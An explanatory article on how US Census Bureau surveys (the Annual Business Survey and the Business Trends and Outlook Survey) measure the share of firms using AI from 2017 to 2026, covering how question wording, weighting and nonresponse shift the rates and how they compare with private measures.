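# Firm-Level AI Adoption Rates in US Census Bureau Surveys

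## The Annual Business Survey and the first national count of AI use

An AI use rate is the share of businesses that answer yes when a survey asks whether they use artificial intelligence. The official US rates come from two Census Bureau surveys of employer businesses (those with at least one paid employee). The Annual Business Survey (ABS) is a long yearly questionnaire that the Bureau conducts with the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. It produced the first large national count, for 2017. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is much shorter, comes out every two weeks and has included AI questions since September 2023. Its AI use rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

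Forecasters cite these rates because AI cannot raise output at a firm that does not use it. Their forecasts differ widely. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, contrast the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who expect a sustained period of high productivity growth, with Gordon, who is less optimistic. Forecasters who expect slow growth can cite the low use rate, and those who expect a boom within a few years have to explain how the rate will become high in that time.

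Both camps draw on economic history and use two of its terms. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in many industries. A diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and being widely used, or between its use and a visible economic effect.

### Counting firms and counting workers

The same survey answers can give two very different adoption rates. A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use AI, with each firm counted once whatever its size. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employers use AI, whether or not those workers use it themselves.

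In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have 5 workers each, and 20% of these (18 firms) use AI. The other 10 have 200 workers each, and 40% of these (4 firms) use AI. In total, 22 of the 100 firms use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 22%. Those 22 firms employ 18 × 5 + 4 × 200 = 890 of the economy's 90 × 5 + 10 × 200 = 2,450 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is about 36%.

More than three quarters of American employer firms have fewer than 10 employees, so a firm-weighted rate mostly reflects very small businesses. An employment-weighted rate gives large firms more weight, even if they use little AI. If a company with 50,000 employees runs one machine-vision system in one plant, all 50,000 count in the numerator.

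### The count for 2017

The Census Bureau sent the 2018 ABS to about 850,000 firms, and 69% responded. That is a very high response rate for this kind of survey, compared with between 5% and 19% across the EU's member states for a Eurostat survey on AI. In *AI adoption in America* (2024), McElheran, Li and colleagues matched the answers to the Bureau's administrative records of employment and revenue. They kept the 447,000 firms with sufficiently complete answers about AI, then weighted them by size, age and industry to represent just over 4 million firms nationwide.

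The survey asked about ten advanced technologies and how far the firm used each in producing goods or services during 2017. Five of the ten counted as AI:

- machine learning
- machine vision, which inspects or recognises images automatically
- natural language processing
- voice recognition software
- automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around a facility without a driver

A firm could answer that it was only testing a technology, or that it was using the technology in less than 5%, 5% to 25%, or more than 25% of production. A firm counted as an AI user if it gave any of the last three answers for at least one of the five technologies.

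By that rule, 5.8% of firms used AI in 2017, and they employed 18.2% of workers. Machine learning was the most common of the five technologies, used by 2.9% of firms, and guided vehicles were the least common, at 0.8%. Another 1.1% of firms were testing at least one of the technologies but not yet using it in production. McElheran and colleagues saw little sign that the rates were about to change dramatically, because so few firms were at the testing stage. Only 2.2% of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production.

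Firm size explains most of the gap between 5.8% and 18.2%. A majority of firms with more than 5,000 workers reported some AI use, and over a quarter of the largest reported using it intensively. Part of this is arithmetic, since a large firm is like many small ones combined and counts as a user if any one of them uses AI. But McElheran and colleagues point out that this effect alone would predict higher rates among large firms than they found.

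AI use was highest in manufacturing and information, at about 12% each, and was around 4% in construction and retail. It was below 6% in finance, insurance and real estate, which is surprisingly low for industries that keep so much of their information in digital form. Among detailed industries outside manufacturing, medical and diagnostic laboratories had the highest rate at nearly 24%, and physicians' offices were second at 19%, both higher than software publishers at just under 16%.

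Among firms of similar size in the same industry, younger ones were more likely to use AI, by one or two percentage points. Owners answered detailed questions about themselves and their plans, which let McElheran and colleagues study about 75,000 startups no more than five years old. Overall, 6.0% of these startups used AI, close to the rate for other firms, but use varied widely among them. The rate was 18.8% for startups with venture capital. It was 11.9% for those that had recently changed how they make or deliver things, compared with 4.6% for the rest. Owners of AI-using startups were more likely to hold advanced degrees and to have owned a business before. Owners who wanted flexible hours or a better balance of work and family were less likely to use AI, at least in the four sectors where AI was most common.

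Firms that used AI also tended to use other technology. Firms that bought cloud services were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not, and firms with digital records were 2 points more likely. Of the few firms with robots, 57.5% used at least one of the five AI technologies. This affects how fast AI spreads, because a firm without digital records or cloud services has other things to buy and learn first.

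AI use among startups was high in some expected places, such as Silicon Valley and North Carolina's Research Triangle, and in some less expected ones, including Nashville, San Antonio, Las Vegas, New Orleans, San Diego and Tampa. When the data were weighted by employment, Riverside, California, moved ahead of the Bay Area, and Louisville, Columbus, Austin and Atlanta became prominent. Startups in big metropolitan areas used AI slightly more than rural ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for funding, innovation and the owner's background.

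Faster-growing startups were slightly more likely to use AI. An extra 10 percentage points of annual revenue growth in a firm's first three years was associated with a 0.13-point higher chance of using AI, or 0.06 points after adjusting for the firm's other traits. The survey did not record when firms adopted AI, so it cannot show whether the growth or the AI came first. Growing firms may simply have more money and more reason to buy new tools. McElheran and colleagues make no causal claim, and their fullest model of startups explains only 23% of the variation in AI use.

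### What the 2017 figure cannot settle

The study covers only one year, so on its own it cannot show whether AI use was rising, falling or steady. It also leaves out any firm that adopted AI and failed before the survey went out.

The second limit is that the 5.8% may include technology that would not now be considered AI. The 2018 questionnaire did not label any of the ten technologies as AI. Zolas and colleagues classed the five as "AI-related" in a 2020 overview of the survey. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) concede in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, a Census Bureau review of its own AI measures, that this grouping may be broader than the definitions in later surveys. They note that early voice recognition often used hand-written rules and statistical methods that few people would now call AI. The survey's definitions covered any software that converts speech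 to text and any driverless vehicle with software and sensors.

This probably explains some of the odder industry results. Voice recognition was most common in health care and legal services, so many of those physicians' offices may have been counted because of their dictation software. That would also fit the heavy use reported in health care, since a practice that dictates all its notes could fairly say it uses the technology in more than a quarter of its work. The published figures do not show how many of the 5.8% would be excluded under a stricter definition.

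### The 2019 survey and its lower figure

The next year's ABS asked about AI by name. Its technology module covered five technologies relevant to automation: AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialized software and cloud computing. It defined AI as the branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent", then defined intelligence. The Bureau sampled over 300,000 firms and asked about their use of these technologies at any time from 2016 to 2018.

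Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found in *Automation and the Workforce* that 3.2% of firms used AI in that period and that these firms employed 12.6% of workers. Only robotics was less common, at 2.0% of firms, while 40.2% used specialized software and 34.0% used cloud computing. Dinlersoz and colleagues reported that 49% of the firms not using AI said it did not apply to their business, and only 7% said it was too expensive.

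The drop from 5.8% to 3.2% reflects a change in the question, not a decline in AI use. The 2016–18 window includes all of 2017, so a firm that used AI in 2017 should have said yes both times, and the three-year window should have caught more users than the one-year window. But in 2019, a firm with driverless carts could report them as robotics or dedicated equipment instead of AI, and a firm with dictation software could report it as specialized software.

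The robotics figures support this reading. Both questionnaires defined robots similarly, as reprogrammable machines that work automatically, and the share of firms using them rose from 1.4% to 2.0%. The sector figures also support it. AI use fell from about 12% to under 5% in manufacturing, where guided vehicles and machine vision would matter most, but only from about 12% to a little under 10% in the information sector.

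Asking about AI by name leads to the opposite error, an undercount, because a firm whose accounting package uses machine learning to flag strange invoices may not think of itself as an AI user. The 3.2% figure is likely closer to what most people mean by AI, but it is a rough lower bound.

### The firms that did not know

Both studies excluded firms that answered "don't know". This in effect assumes that those firms would have split between yes and no in the same proportions as the other firms, and it produces a higher use rate than keeping them in the denominator would. Bonney and colleagues warn against comparing the ABS rates with BTOS rates because the standard BTOS rate keeps these firms in the denominator.

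The assumption is weakest for large firms. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) reports that in the 2023 ABS, which repeated many of the 2019 questions, 24.2% of firms with fewer than 10 employees did not know whether they used AI, compared with 39.9% of firms with 10,000 or more. The person who fills in the form at a very large company may work in accounts and not know what the logistics division bought last year. Large firms account for most of an employment-weighted rate, so the 18.2% and the 12.6% are less reliable than the firm-weighted figures. If anything, they are probably too low, since somebody in a company of that size is quite likely using AI.

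### Later ABS figures

The ABS continued to ask about AI after 2019, but its questions varied. The 2021 survey repeated the 2018 questions, and the Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* gives results for individual technologies. The 2022 survey asked how much a firm used AI, with "a little" as the lowest level of use. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* (December 2024) reports the results.

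| Survey | Period asked about | What counted | Share of firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ABS | 2017 | Use of any of five technologies without an AI label | 5.8% | McElheran and colleagues |
| 2019 ABS | 2016–18 | Use of AI, by name | 3.2% | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 2021 ABS | 2020 | Use or testing of each technology separately | about 1% to 3% each | Pew Research Center |
| 2022 ABS | 2021 | Use of AI at least "a little" | 5% | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
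| 2023 ABS | 2020–22 | Use of AI, by name, with "don't know" kept in the total | 2.9% | National Science Board |

The percentages in the column can be meaningfully compared only between surveys that asked similar questions. The 2021 survey found each technology at roughly its 2017 level, when the range was 0.8% to 2.9%, so measured use had changed little in three years. The 2023 survey can be compared with the 2019 survey, but its 2.9% is a share of all firms, including the 24.6% that answered "don't know", while the 3.2% from 2019 excludes such answers. Excluding them from the 2023 survey raises its figure to about 3.8%. That suggests a small rise over four years, though with a quarter of firms unsure, even the direction of the change is uncertain.

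The 2022 survey's 5% rate for 2021 was nearly twice the 2023 survey's rate for 2020–22, even though the later survey's period included 2021. This again shows how much wording matters, since some firms that answered "a little" in the 2022 survey might otherwise have said no. The gap was just as wide among the largest firms. In the 2022 survey, 45% of companies with 10,000 to 24,999 employees used AI, against 22.2% of those with 10,000 or more in the 2023 survey. Much of this difference could come from large firms that did not know whether they used AI. Excluding them raises the 22.2% to about 37%.

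The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) dates 68.0% of AI adoption to 2021 and 2022. If that is a share of the firms using AI, only about 1% of all firms were using it in 2020–22 and had adopted it before 2021. Yet 3.2% had reported using it in 2016–18. Some of those early users must have closed or stopped using AI. Others may have changed their minds about what counts as AI.

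The last of these reference periods ends in December 2022, one month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ABS results typically appear about two years after the period they describe, so the Census Bureau's researchers turned to the BTOS to track later AI use without that wait.

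## The Business Trends and Outlook Survey from 2023 to 2026

The Census Bureau launched the BTOS in July 2022 to track business conditions such as employment and prices. At first the survey covered only businesses with a single location. In September 2023 the Bureau extended it to businesses with multiple locations and began asking whether they had used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expected to use it in the next six months.

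### How the survey works

Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its register of employers. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it sorts them by industry, location and payroll, then distributes them across six panels of about 200,000 so that the panels resemble one another. The panels respond in turn, each for two weeks once every 12 weeks, so a business receives four or five questionnaires during its year in the sample. Participation is voluntary, and the Bureau weights the answers to adjust for businesses that do not reply.

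The early October 2026 wave is typical. On Monday 5 October, the Bureau emailed one panel and asked about AI use from 21 September to 4 October. The panel had until midnight on Sunday 18 October to reply, and the Bureau published the results on Thursday 22 October, 18 days after the end of the period the survey covered.

Some writers date a survey wave by the last day of the period its question covers and others by the last day of collection, so the same figure can appear under two dates. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau gives 19.8% as of 3 May 2026, but this figure describes the two weeks ending 19 April. The dates below refer to the period the question covered.

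Successive waves go to different businesses, so the AI use rate fluctuates. It fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later, and was back at 18.9% by early March. Analysts often prefer a six-wave average because it covers every panel once. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports about 20,000 responses per wave in late 2025. For a rate near 24%, a simple random sample of that size would have a 90% margin of error of about half a percentage point, and the BTOS margin is probably somewhat wider because of the weighting.

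### The original question

From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The Bureau wanted to capture significant uses, so a shop owner who drafted emails with a chatbot could correctly answer no.

By this measure, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4% at the end of February 2024. The rate reached 9.7% in early August 2025 and about 10% in September 2025, the last wave that used the question. Allen calculates that the rate grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to that September, although growth slowed in the second quarter.

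Bonney and colleagues recalculated the February 2024 figure by excluding "do not know" answers, as the ABS does, which raised it from 5.4% to 6.0%. That is nearly double the 3.2% that the 2019 ABS found for 2016–18, and well above the roughly 3.8% that the 2023 ABS implies for 2020–22. The true increase may be larger, because the ABS counted any use within three years, while the BTOS counted only use within two weeks.

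On the same basis, however, the employment-weighted rate fell from 12.6% in the 2019 ABS to an average of 9.4% from September 2023 to February 2024. Excluding firms that did not know whether they used AI removes many large employers from the count, because those firms had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users. The fall is therefore unlikely to mean that large companies had stopped using AI.

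Small firms, however, reported more AI use than expected from the ABS results. The rate was 5.5% for firms with one to four employees, compared with 4.8% for firms with 100 to 249. Only firms with 250 or more employees had a higher rate than the smallest firms, at 7.2%. Among firms up to five years old, 7.1% used AI, compared with 2.8% in the oldest group.

### The broadened question and the jump to 17%

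The federal government shutdown of October and November 2025 stopped the survey for three waves, and the Bureau did not try to collect the missing answers afterwards. When the survey resumed on 17 November, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" and kept the same examples.

The old phrase had been hard to apply. Goldschlag, a co-author of the Bonney study who now writes for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only used AI to automate its customer service. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says the phrase was vague and left out back-office work. The Bureau's interviews with respondents had found much the same problems. When the Bureau tested its questions in 2023, respondents were most often confused about which technologies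 count as AI, and the change did less to address that.

The first wave with the broadened question, for the two weeks ending 16 November, gave a rate of 17.3%. The Bureau started a new series with that wave and left a gap in its charts for the missing waves.

The 7-point difference between 10% and 17% combines firms that started using AI with firms that changed their answer only because the question changed. A manufacturer that used AI only for marketing, for example, would have correctly answered no in September and yes in November without changing its use of AI. No published wave asked both questions, so nobody can separate the two groups exactly. At the previous year's pace of 3.9 points a year, two months would have added roughly 0.6 points, which leaves more than 6 points for the new wording. The new series also rose only from 17.2% in late November to 17.7% in late December, which makes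 a sudden rush to adopt AI just before it began unlikely.

The jump also differed greatly between industries, so no single multiplier can convert old rates into new ones. Allen puts it at 47% in professional, scientific and technical services (10.6 points) and at 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). These figures imply that manufacturing went from about 4.7% to about 12%. It makes sense that the proportional jump was largest in manufacturing, since a factory's production is easy to tell apart from its office work, while at a law or accounting firm much of the office work is the service.

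### Growth since November 2025

The consultancy Kent Applied compiles the Census results, and its *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the national rate for every wave since the wording changed. The table combines some of these rates with the earlier figures.

| Period asked about | Question | AI use rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Original | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Original | 5.4% |
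| Early August 2025 | Original | 9.7% |
| September 2025 | Original | about 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | Broadened | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 25 January 2026 | Broadened | 18.9% |
| Two weeks to 19 April 2026 | Broadened | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 28 June 2026 | Broadened | 21.7% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Broadened | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | Renamed | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Renamed | 25.0% |

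The rate under the broadened question rose by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to 19 April and then faster, by 4.8 points, in the next 24 weeks. The Bureau introduced a new sample at the end of July, which could have disturbed the series, but the rate rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% that month.

The increase from mid-November to early October was 7.3 points, nearly twice the increase under the original question in its last full year. Proportionally, the increase was slower, at 42% in under 11 months compared with 68% in 12. The fairer comparison depends on how fast the number of firms using AI only in the back office was growing before November 2025, and the original question did not count those firms.

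*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports an employment-weighted AI adoption rate of 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, when the firm-weighted rate was 18%.

### The renamed question

In September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI. The Bureau rewrote its questionnaire to comply, and since 19 October the survey has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The programmer Simon Willison reported the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

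The examples in the question also changed, from the short list of technologies to data analysis, customer service agents, forecasting, pricing, quality control, and generative SI for marketing, product design or coding. The unfamiliar name could discourage some users from answering yes, while the examples could remind others of something they do every day. These effects would partly offset each other, so each might be larger than the overall change.

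In the first results with this wording, published on 5 November, the rate dipped from 24.6% to 24.2%. In the next, published on 19 November, it rose to 25.0%. The rate had been rising by roughly half a point per wave since late July, and at that pace it would have reached about 25.7% by 1 November. The renaming may have lowered it by less than a point, but that is close to the margin of error, and there was no change comparable to the 2025 jump.

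The share of "do not know" answers changed more clearly. It was 10% to 11% in late 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that it rose to 13.9% after the renaming, but that nobody has established a link between the two. If the share was still about 10.5% in early October, excluding these answers, as the ABS does, would raise that period's AI use rate from 24.6% to 27.5%, and the latest rate from 25.0% to about 29%. AI use would then seem to have risen by 1.5 points in a month, mostly because more firms were unsure.

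On 4 December, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that business use of AI had risen 0.4 points to 25.0%, without giving this background. The article cited a Goldman Sachs tracker built on the Census data. The increase matches the difference between the last wave with the broadened question and the 1 November wave, so it appears to compare answers to differently worded questions.

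### Use by firm size and industry

Willison averaged the last six waves before the renaming, which cover the period from mid-July to 4 October 2026, for each of the survey's size groups:

| Employees | AI use rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

As in 2023–24, the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those just above them in size, but the gap between the smallest and large firms has widened. In the spring of 2026, AI use rose by a statistically significant amount only among firms with at least 20 employees, and under 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI. The smallest firms caught up somewhat over the summer, but by December the Goldman tracker showed growth slowing again among firms with fewer than 10 employees.

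AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In the winter of 2023–24, the rate ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. In April 2026, under the broadened question, it was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. AI use in finance had grown especially fast under the original question, by 127% in the year to September 2025. The rate in health care and social assistance reached 27.6% in early October 2026, though nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care providers. The Goldman tracker, which uses narrower industry groups, shows rates above 60% for computing and publishing firms.

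The 4.7% AI use rate implied for manufacturing in September 2025 is, surprisingly, about the same as the sector's rate in the 2019 ABS, even though the national rate had roughly tripled in the meantime. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, but this suggests that very little of the growth in AI use up to then took place in manufacturing.

All the industry rates exclude companies that operate in several sectors. The Bureau cannot assign these companies to any one sector, so it counts them only in the national total. The industry rates therefore leave out many of the country's biggest employers.

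### Apollo's chart of a decline

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data by firm size, titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. The six-wave average for firms with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14% in July and fell to about 12% by the end of the summer. The averages for some other size groups had also begun to fall.

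In Allen's breakdown, large firms account for only 2.2% of responses, or about 440 per wave. For a rate of 13%, that gives a 90% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way in a single wave and about 1 point in a six-wave average, before accounting for weighting. A two-point fall is larger than the six-wave margin, but not by enough to justify a headline. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025. Over the summer, responses from a new set of large companies gradually replaced the old ones in the average, and that change alone could have lowered it.

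The later data do not fit a decline. Willison's updated chart shows AI use among large firms at around 30% in early 2026 and 40.7% in October. The step from 12% to 30% is mostly due to the broadened question, so it is not evidence for or against Apollo's claim, but the further rise of about ten points came entirely under one wording. Large firms may still have cut back a little on AI in production in the summer of 2025, but the Census Bureau stopped asking the original question too soon afterwards to tell.

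### Expected use and actual use

The survey asks both users and non-users of AI whether they expect to use it within six months, so the 28.2% of businesses that expect to do so is a forecast of total use, about 3 points above the current rate of 25.0%. In the winter of 2023–24, about half the firms that expected to use AI were already using it. Lichtenberg writes that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI, as if these businesses were in addition to the 25.0% that already do.

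Bonney and colleagues found that 67.9% of firms using AI in that first winter expected to be using it six months later, while 14.5% did not and 17.6% were unsure. They take this as a sign that many firms were still experimenting.

Firms' early forecasts of their AI use were too high. In September 2023, 6.3% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but only 5.4% were using it at the end of February 2024. That February, 6.6% expected to be using it by early autumn, but Allen's growth figures imply that the actual rate in September was about 5.7%. Forecasts then improved. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate was close to that by the end of June.

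Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compare firms' forecasts of AI use with their later use across the whole period. They describe a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The trade publication TechInformed reports that just over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error within 2 percentage points, with wide differences between industries. An error of 2 points is small relative to an adoption rate of 21%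 but large relative to a rate of 4%.

The evidence for learning is thin, as Highfill and Samuels acknowledge when they ask for a longer series. The question's wording changed before forecasts made in the summer of 2025 could be checked, so nobody can score them. A different panel of firms also answers the survey six months after each forecast. Many firms give no forecast. In the first winter, 22.9% did not know whether they would be using AI in six months, and any that then adopted it would push actual use above the expected rate.

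Since then firms have begun to underestimate their future AI use again. According to the Goldman tracker, the 25.0% reported in December is 2.3 points above what firms had forecast six months earlier. They made that forecast under the broadened question, so if the new name has lowered the reported rate, the real gap is wider.

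## Why other measures show more business AI use

The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American businesses used AI in December 2025. That same month, 46.6% of businesses on Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for its customers, paid for an AI product. A November survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of American workers had an employer that used AI. Much of the difference arises because the sources cover different groups and measure different things, but some remains after every adjustment possible with the published data.

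### The main alternatives

Ramp counts a business as an AI adopter in any month it makes a payment of any size for an AI product or service. It identifies these purchases from merchant names and the text of receipts and bills. The index covers more than 85,000 customers and counts each one once. The rate reached 55.9% in September 2026, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, puts it at 56.8% in October. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announces changes to the method in June 2026, so part of the ten-point rise since December may come from those changes rather than from greater adoption.

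*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It counted a firm as an AI user if the executive chose anything from this list: data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". The rate was 69% overall and ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The paper describes the overall rate as a share of firms, but the US, UK and German rates are weighted by employment, and only the Australian rate counts each firm equally.

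The American answers come from 1,032 executives who replied to the Atlanta Fed's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen notes that the US rate is 69.4% when each firm is counted once. That rate is close to the four-country figure only by coincidence.

Other surveys ask workers about their own AI use. The Real-Time Population Survey, with 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter, asks whether people use generative AI for their jobs. In November 2025 about 41% did, up from 31% a year earlier. The polling company Gallup asks employees in a randomly recruited panel how often they use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily.

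| Measure | Who or what supplies the data | What counts as use | Period | Weighting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025 | Each firm once | 18% |
| BTOS | Businesses | The same | November 2025 to January 2026 | By employment | 32% |
| Ramp | Customers' payments | Any payment for AI in the month | December 2025 | Each customer once | 46.6% |
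| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives | Any listed technology in current use | November 2025 | By employment | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The same | November 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly by employment | 69% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for one's job | November 2025 | Each worker once | 41% |
| Gallup | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | Each employee once | 53% |

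In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, an even higher share, nearly nine in ten respondents, reported regular AI use in at least one business function (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The survey is a poor guide to the average American business because its 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Weighting

Weighting by employment raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%. Allen judged in early April 2026 that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the biggest cause of the gap between surveys. The Bureau released its AI supplement later that month. The employment-weighted rate from that winter still leaves 46 of the 60 points between the BTOS and the executive survey unexplained.

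Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27.4% of the responses to the executive survey but only 2.2% of those to the BTOS. Firms of this size make up 0.9% of American firms and account for 56.2% of employment. Yet even a BTOS sample of only these firms would have given a rate of around 30% in early 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds rates of 50% to 60%, still below the executive survey's average with each firm counted once.

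Gallup also asks employees whether their organisation has integrated AI tools to improve its practices. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 41% said yes in the first quarter of 2026 and 47% in the second. By August it was 49%. Because a survey of employees counts a large employer many times, this figure is closer to an employment-weighted rate than to the share of US organisations, which is how Gallup's page describes it. The 41% from early 2026 is much nearer to the BTOS's 32% than to the executives' 78%, so the executive survey looks like the outlier, at least on whether firms have deliberately put AI to work.

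### What counts as use

The Bureau's AI supplement that winter also asked about AI use in workers' tasks. Workers used AI this way at 23% of firms, which together had 41% of employment. Some of these firms did not report using AI in any business function. Other firms reported using AI in a business function but had no workers using it in their tasks, so the share of firms with either kind of use must be higher than 23%.

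Staff could use AI without the firm reporting it. An office manager might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot through a personal account without telling the owner. Or the owner might know but think of it as the manager's own habit, just as few firms would say they had adopted a search engine. A firm can also use AI that no employee works with, such as a system that automatically reorders a retailer's stock.

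Allen doubts that hidden use by staff is still a major cause of the gap, since executives report high rates too. That argument applies only to use that executives do not know about. An owner who knows that staff use a chatbot could reasonably choose "text generation using large language models" from a list and still tell the Census Bureau that the business does not use AI.

Bonney and colleagues also point out that firms may not report AI built into software they buy because they don't know they are using it. Ramp quotes a Census Bureau document about interviews in which some respondents first answered no, then described using AI tools that came with their everyday software.

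A list of technologies may remind people of such uses. Eurostat's survey lists eight and asks about use for any business purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production. From that rate and the European pattern, the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) projected that 34% used AI for some purpose. The same projection from the 10% production rate just before the BTOS question was broadened would have been 45%, but the broadened question found only 17% in November 2025.

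The economists suspect that the BTOS's single general question misses uses that firms would report if given a list. Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but excluding them from the BTOS makes little difference. The projection may also be too high. European firms choose from a list of purposes that separates production from marketing, whereas an American advertising agency would have counted AI-written advertisements as producing a service. The original American rate may therefore have included some uses that European firms would report under another purpose.

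Rates also depend on how often or how recently people must have used AI to be counted. Counting only people who use AI at least a few times a week lowers Gallup's rate from 53% to 32%. In the Real-Time Population Survey, counting only people who used AI in the past week lowers the rate less, from 41% to 35%.

Even allowing for these differences, the worker surveys suggest that the BTOS misses some AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, at least 41% have an employer where somebody uses it. The true share should be well above that, since few large employers have every worker using AI. But the supplement puts it at only 41%, which points to an undercount. The populations differ somewhat, as the BTOS leaves out government, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

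### Who answers for the firm

The Bureau usually sends the BTOS to a company-level email address that the firm gave in other Bureau surveys. When the Bureau tested its AI questions, Bonney and colleagues found that some respondents worked in finance or accounting, or did not know the company's technical plans. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues argue that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and may be poorly informed about AI use. The executive survey's organisers recruit people by telephone and confirm their positions, and about 70% of respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers.

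Respondents' lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the gap if they admit to it. In testing, uninformed respondents tended to choose "do not know", and 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents did so in late 2025. If all of their firms used AI, the rate would still be only about 29%. Lack of knowledge could affect the employment-weighted rate more, because respondents at big firms are less likely to know. But if firms with a third of all workers answered "do not know", excluding them would raise that rate from 32% to 48%, still 30 points below the executives' figure.

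Executives' answers may also be biased. Allen suggests that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas security worries may have made firms reluctant to admit using it soon after generative AI became popular. The size of either effect is unknown.

### Who replies at all

About 16% of businesses responded to the BTOS in the winter of 2023–24, which gave Bonney and colleagues a sample of about 164,500. Around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses, responded to the supplement two years later, according to a poster on *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Because about nine in ten businesses did not respond, the result depends on how closely respondents resemble nonrespondents.

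The Census Bureau adjusts for this in two steps. It first groups businesses by state and size (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). If a tenth of the smallest businesses in the Ohio sample reply, each reply counts for ten businesses. The Bureau then adjusts these weights by sector and size, so that small restaurants, for example, count for their proper share even if few reply. Grouping by state, sector and size at once would leave many groups with fewer than ten replies, which would make the weights unstable.

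These weights correct for different response rates across states, sectors and size classes, but not for different response rates between AI users and non-users within a group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 similar businesses use AI and that 100 of the 1,000 reply, so the Bureau counts each reply ten times. If 8% of users and 10.5% of non-users reply, the Bureau hears from 16 users and 84 non-users. Because every reply has the same weight, it estimates that 16% of the businesses use AI, when the true rate is 20%. If 12% of users and 9.5% of non-users reply, the estimate is 24%.

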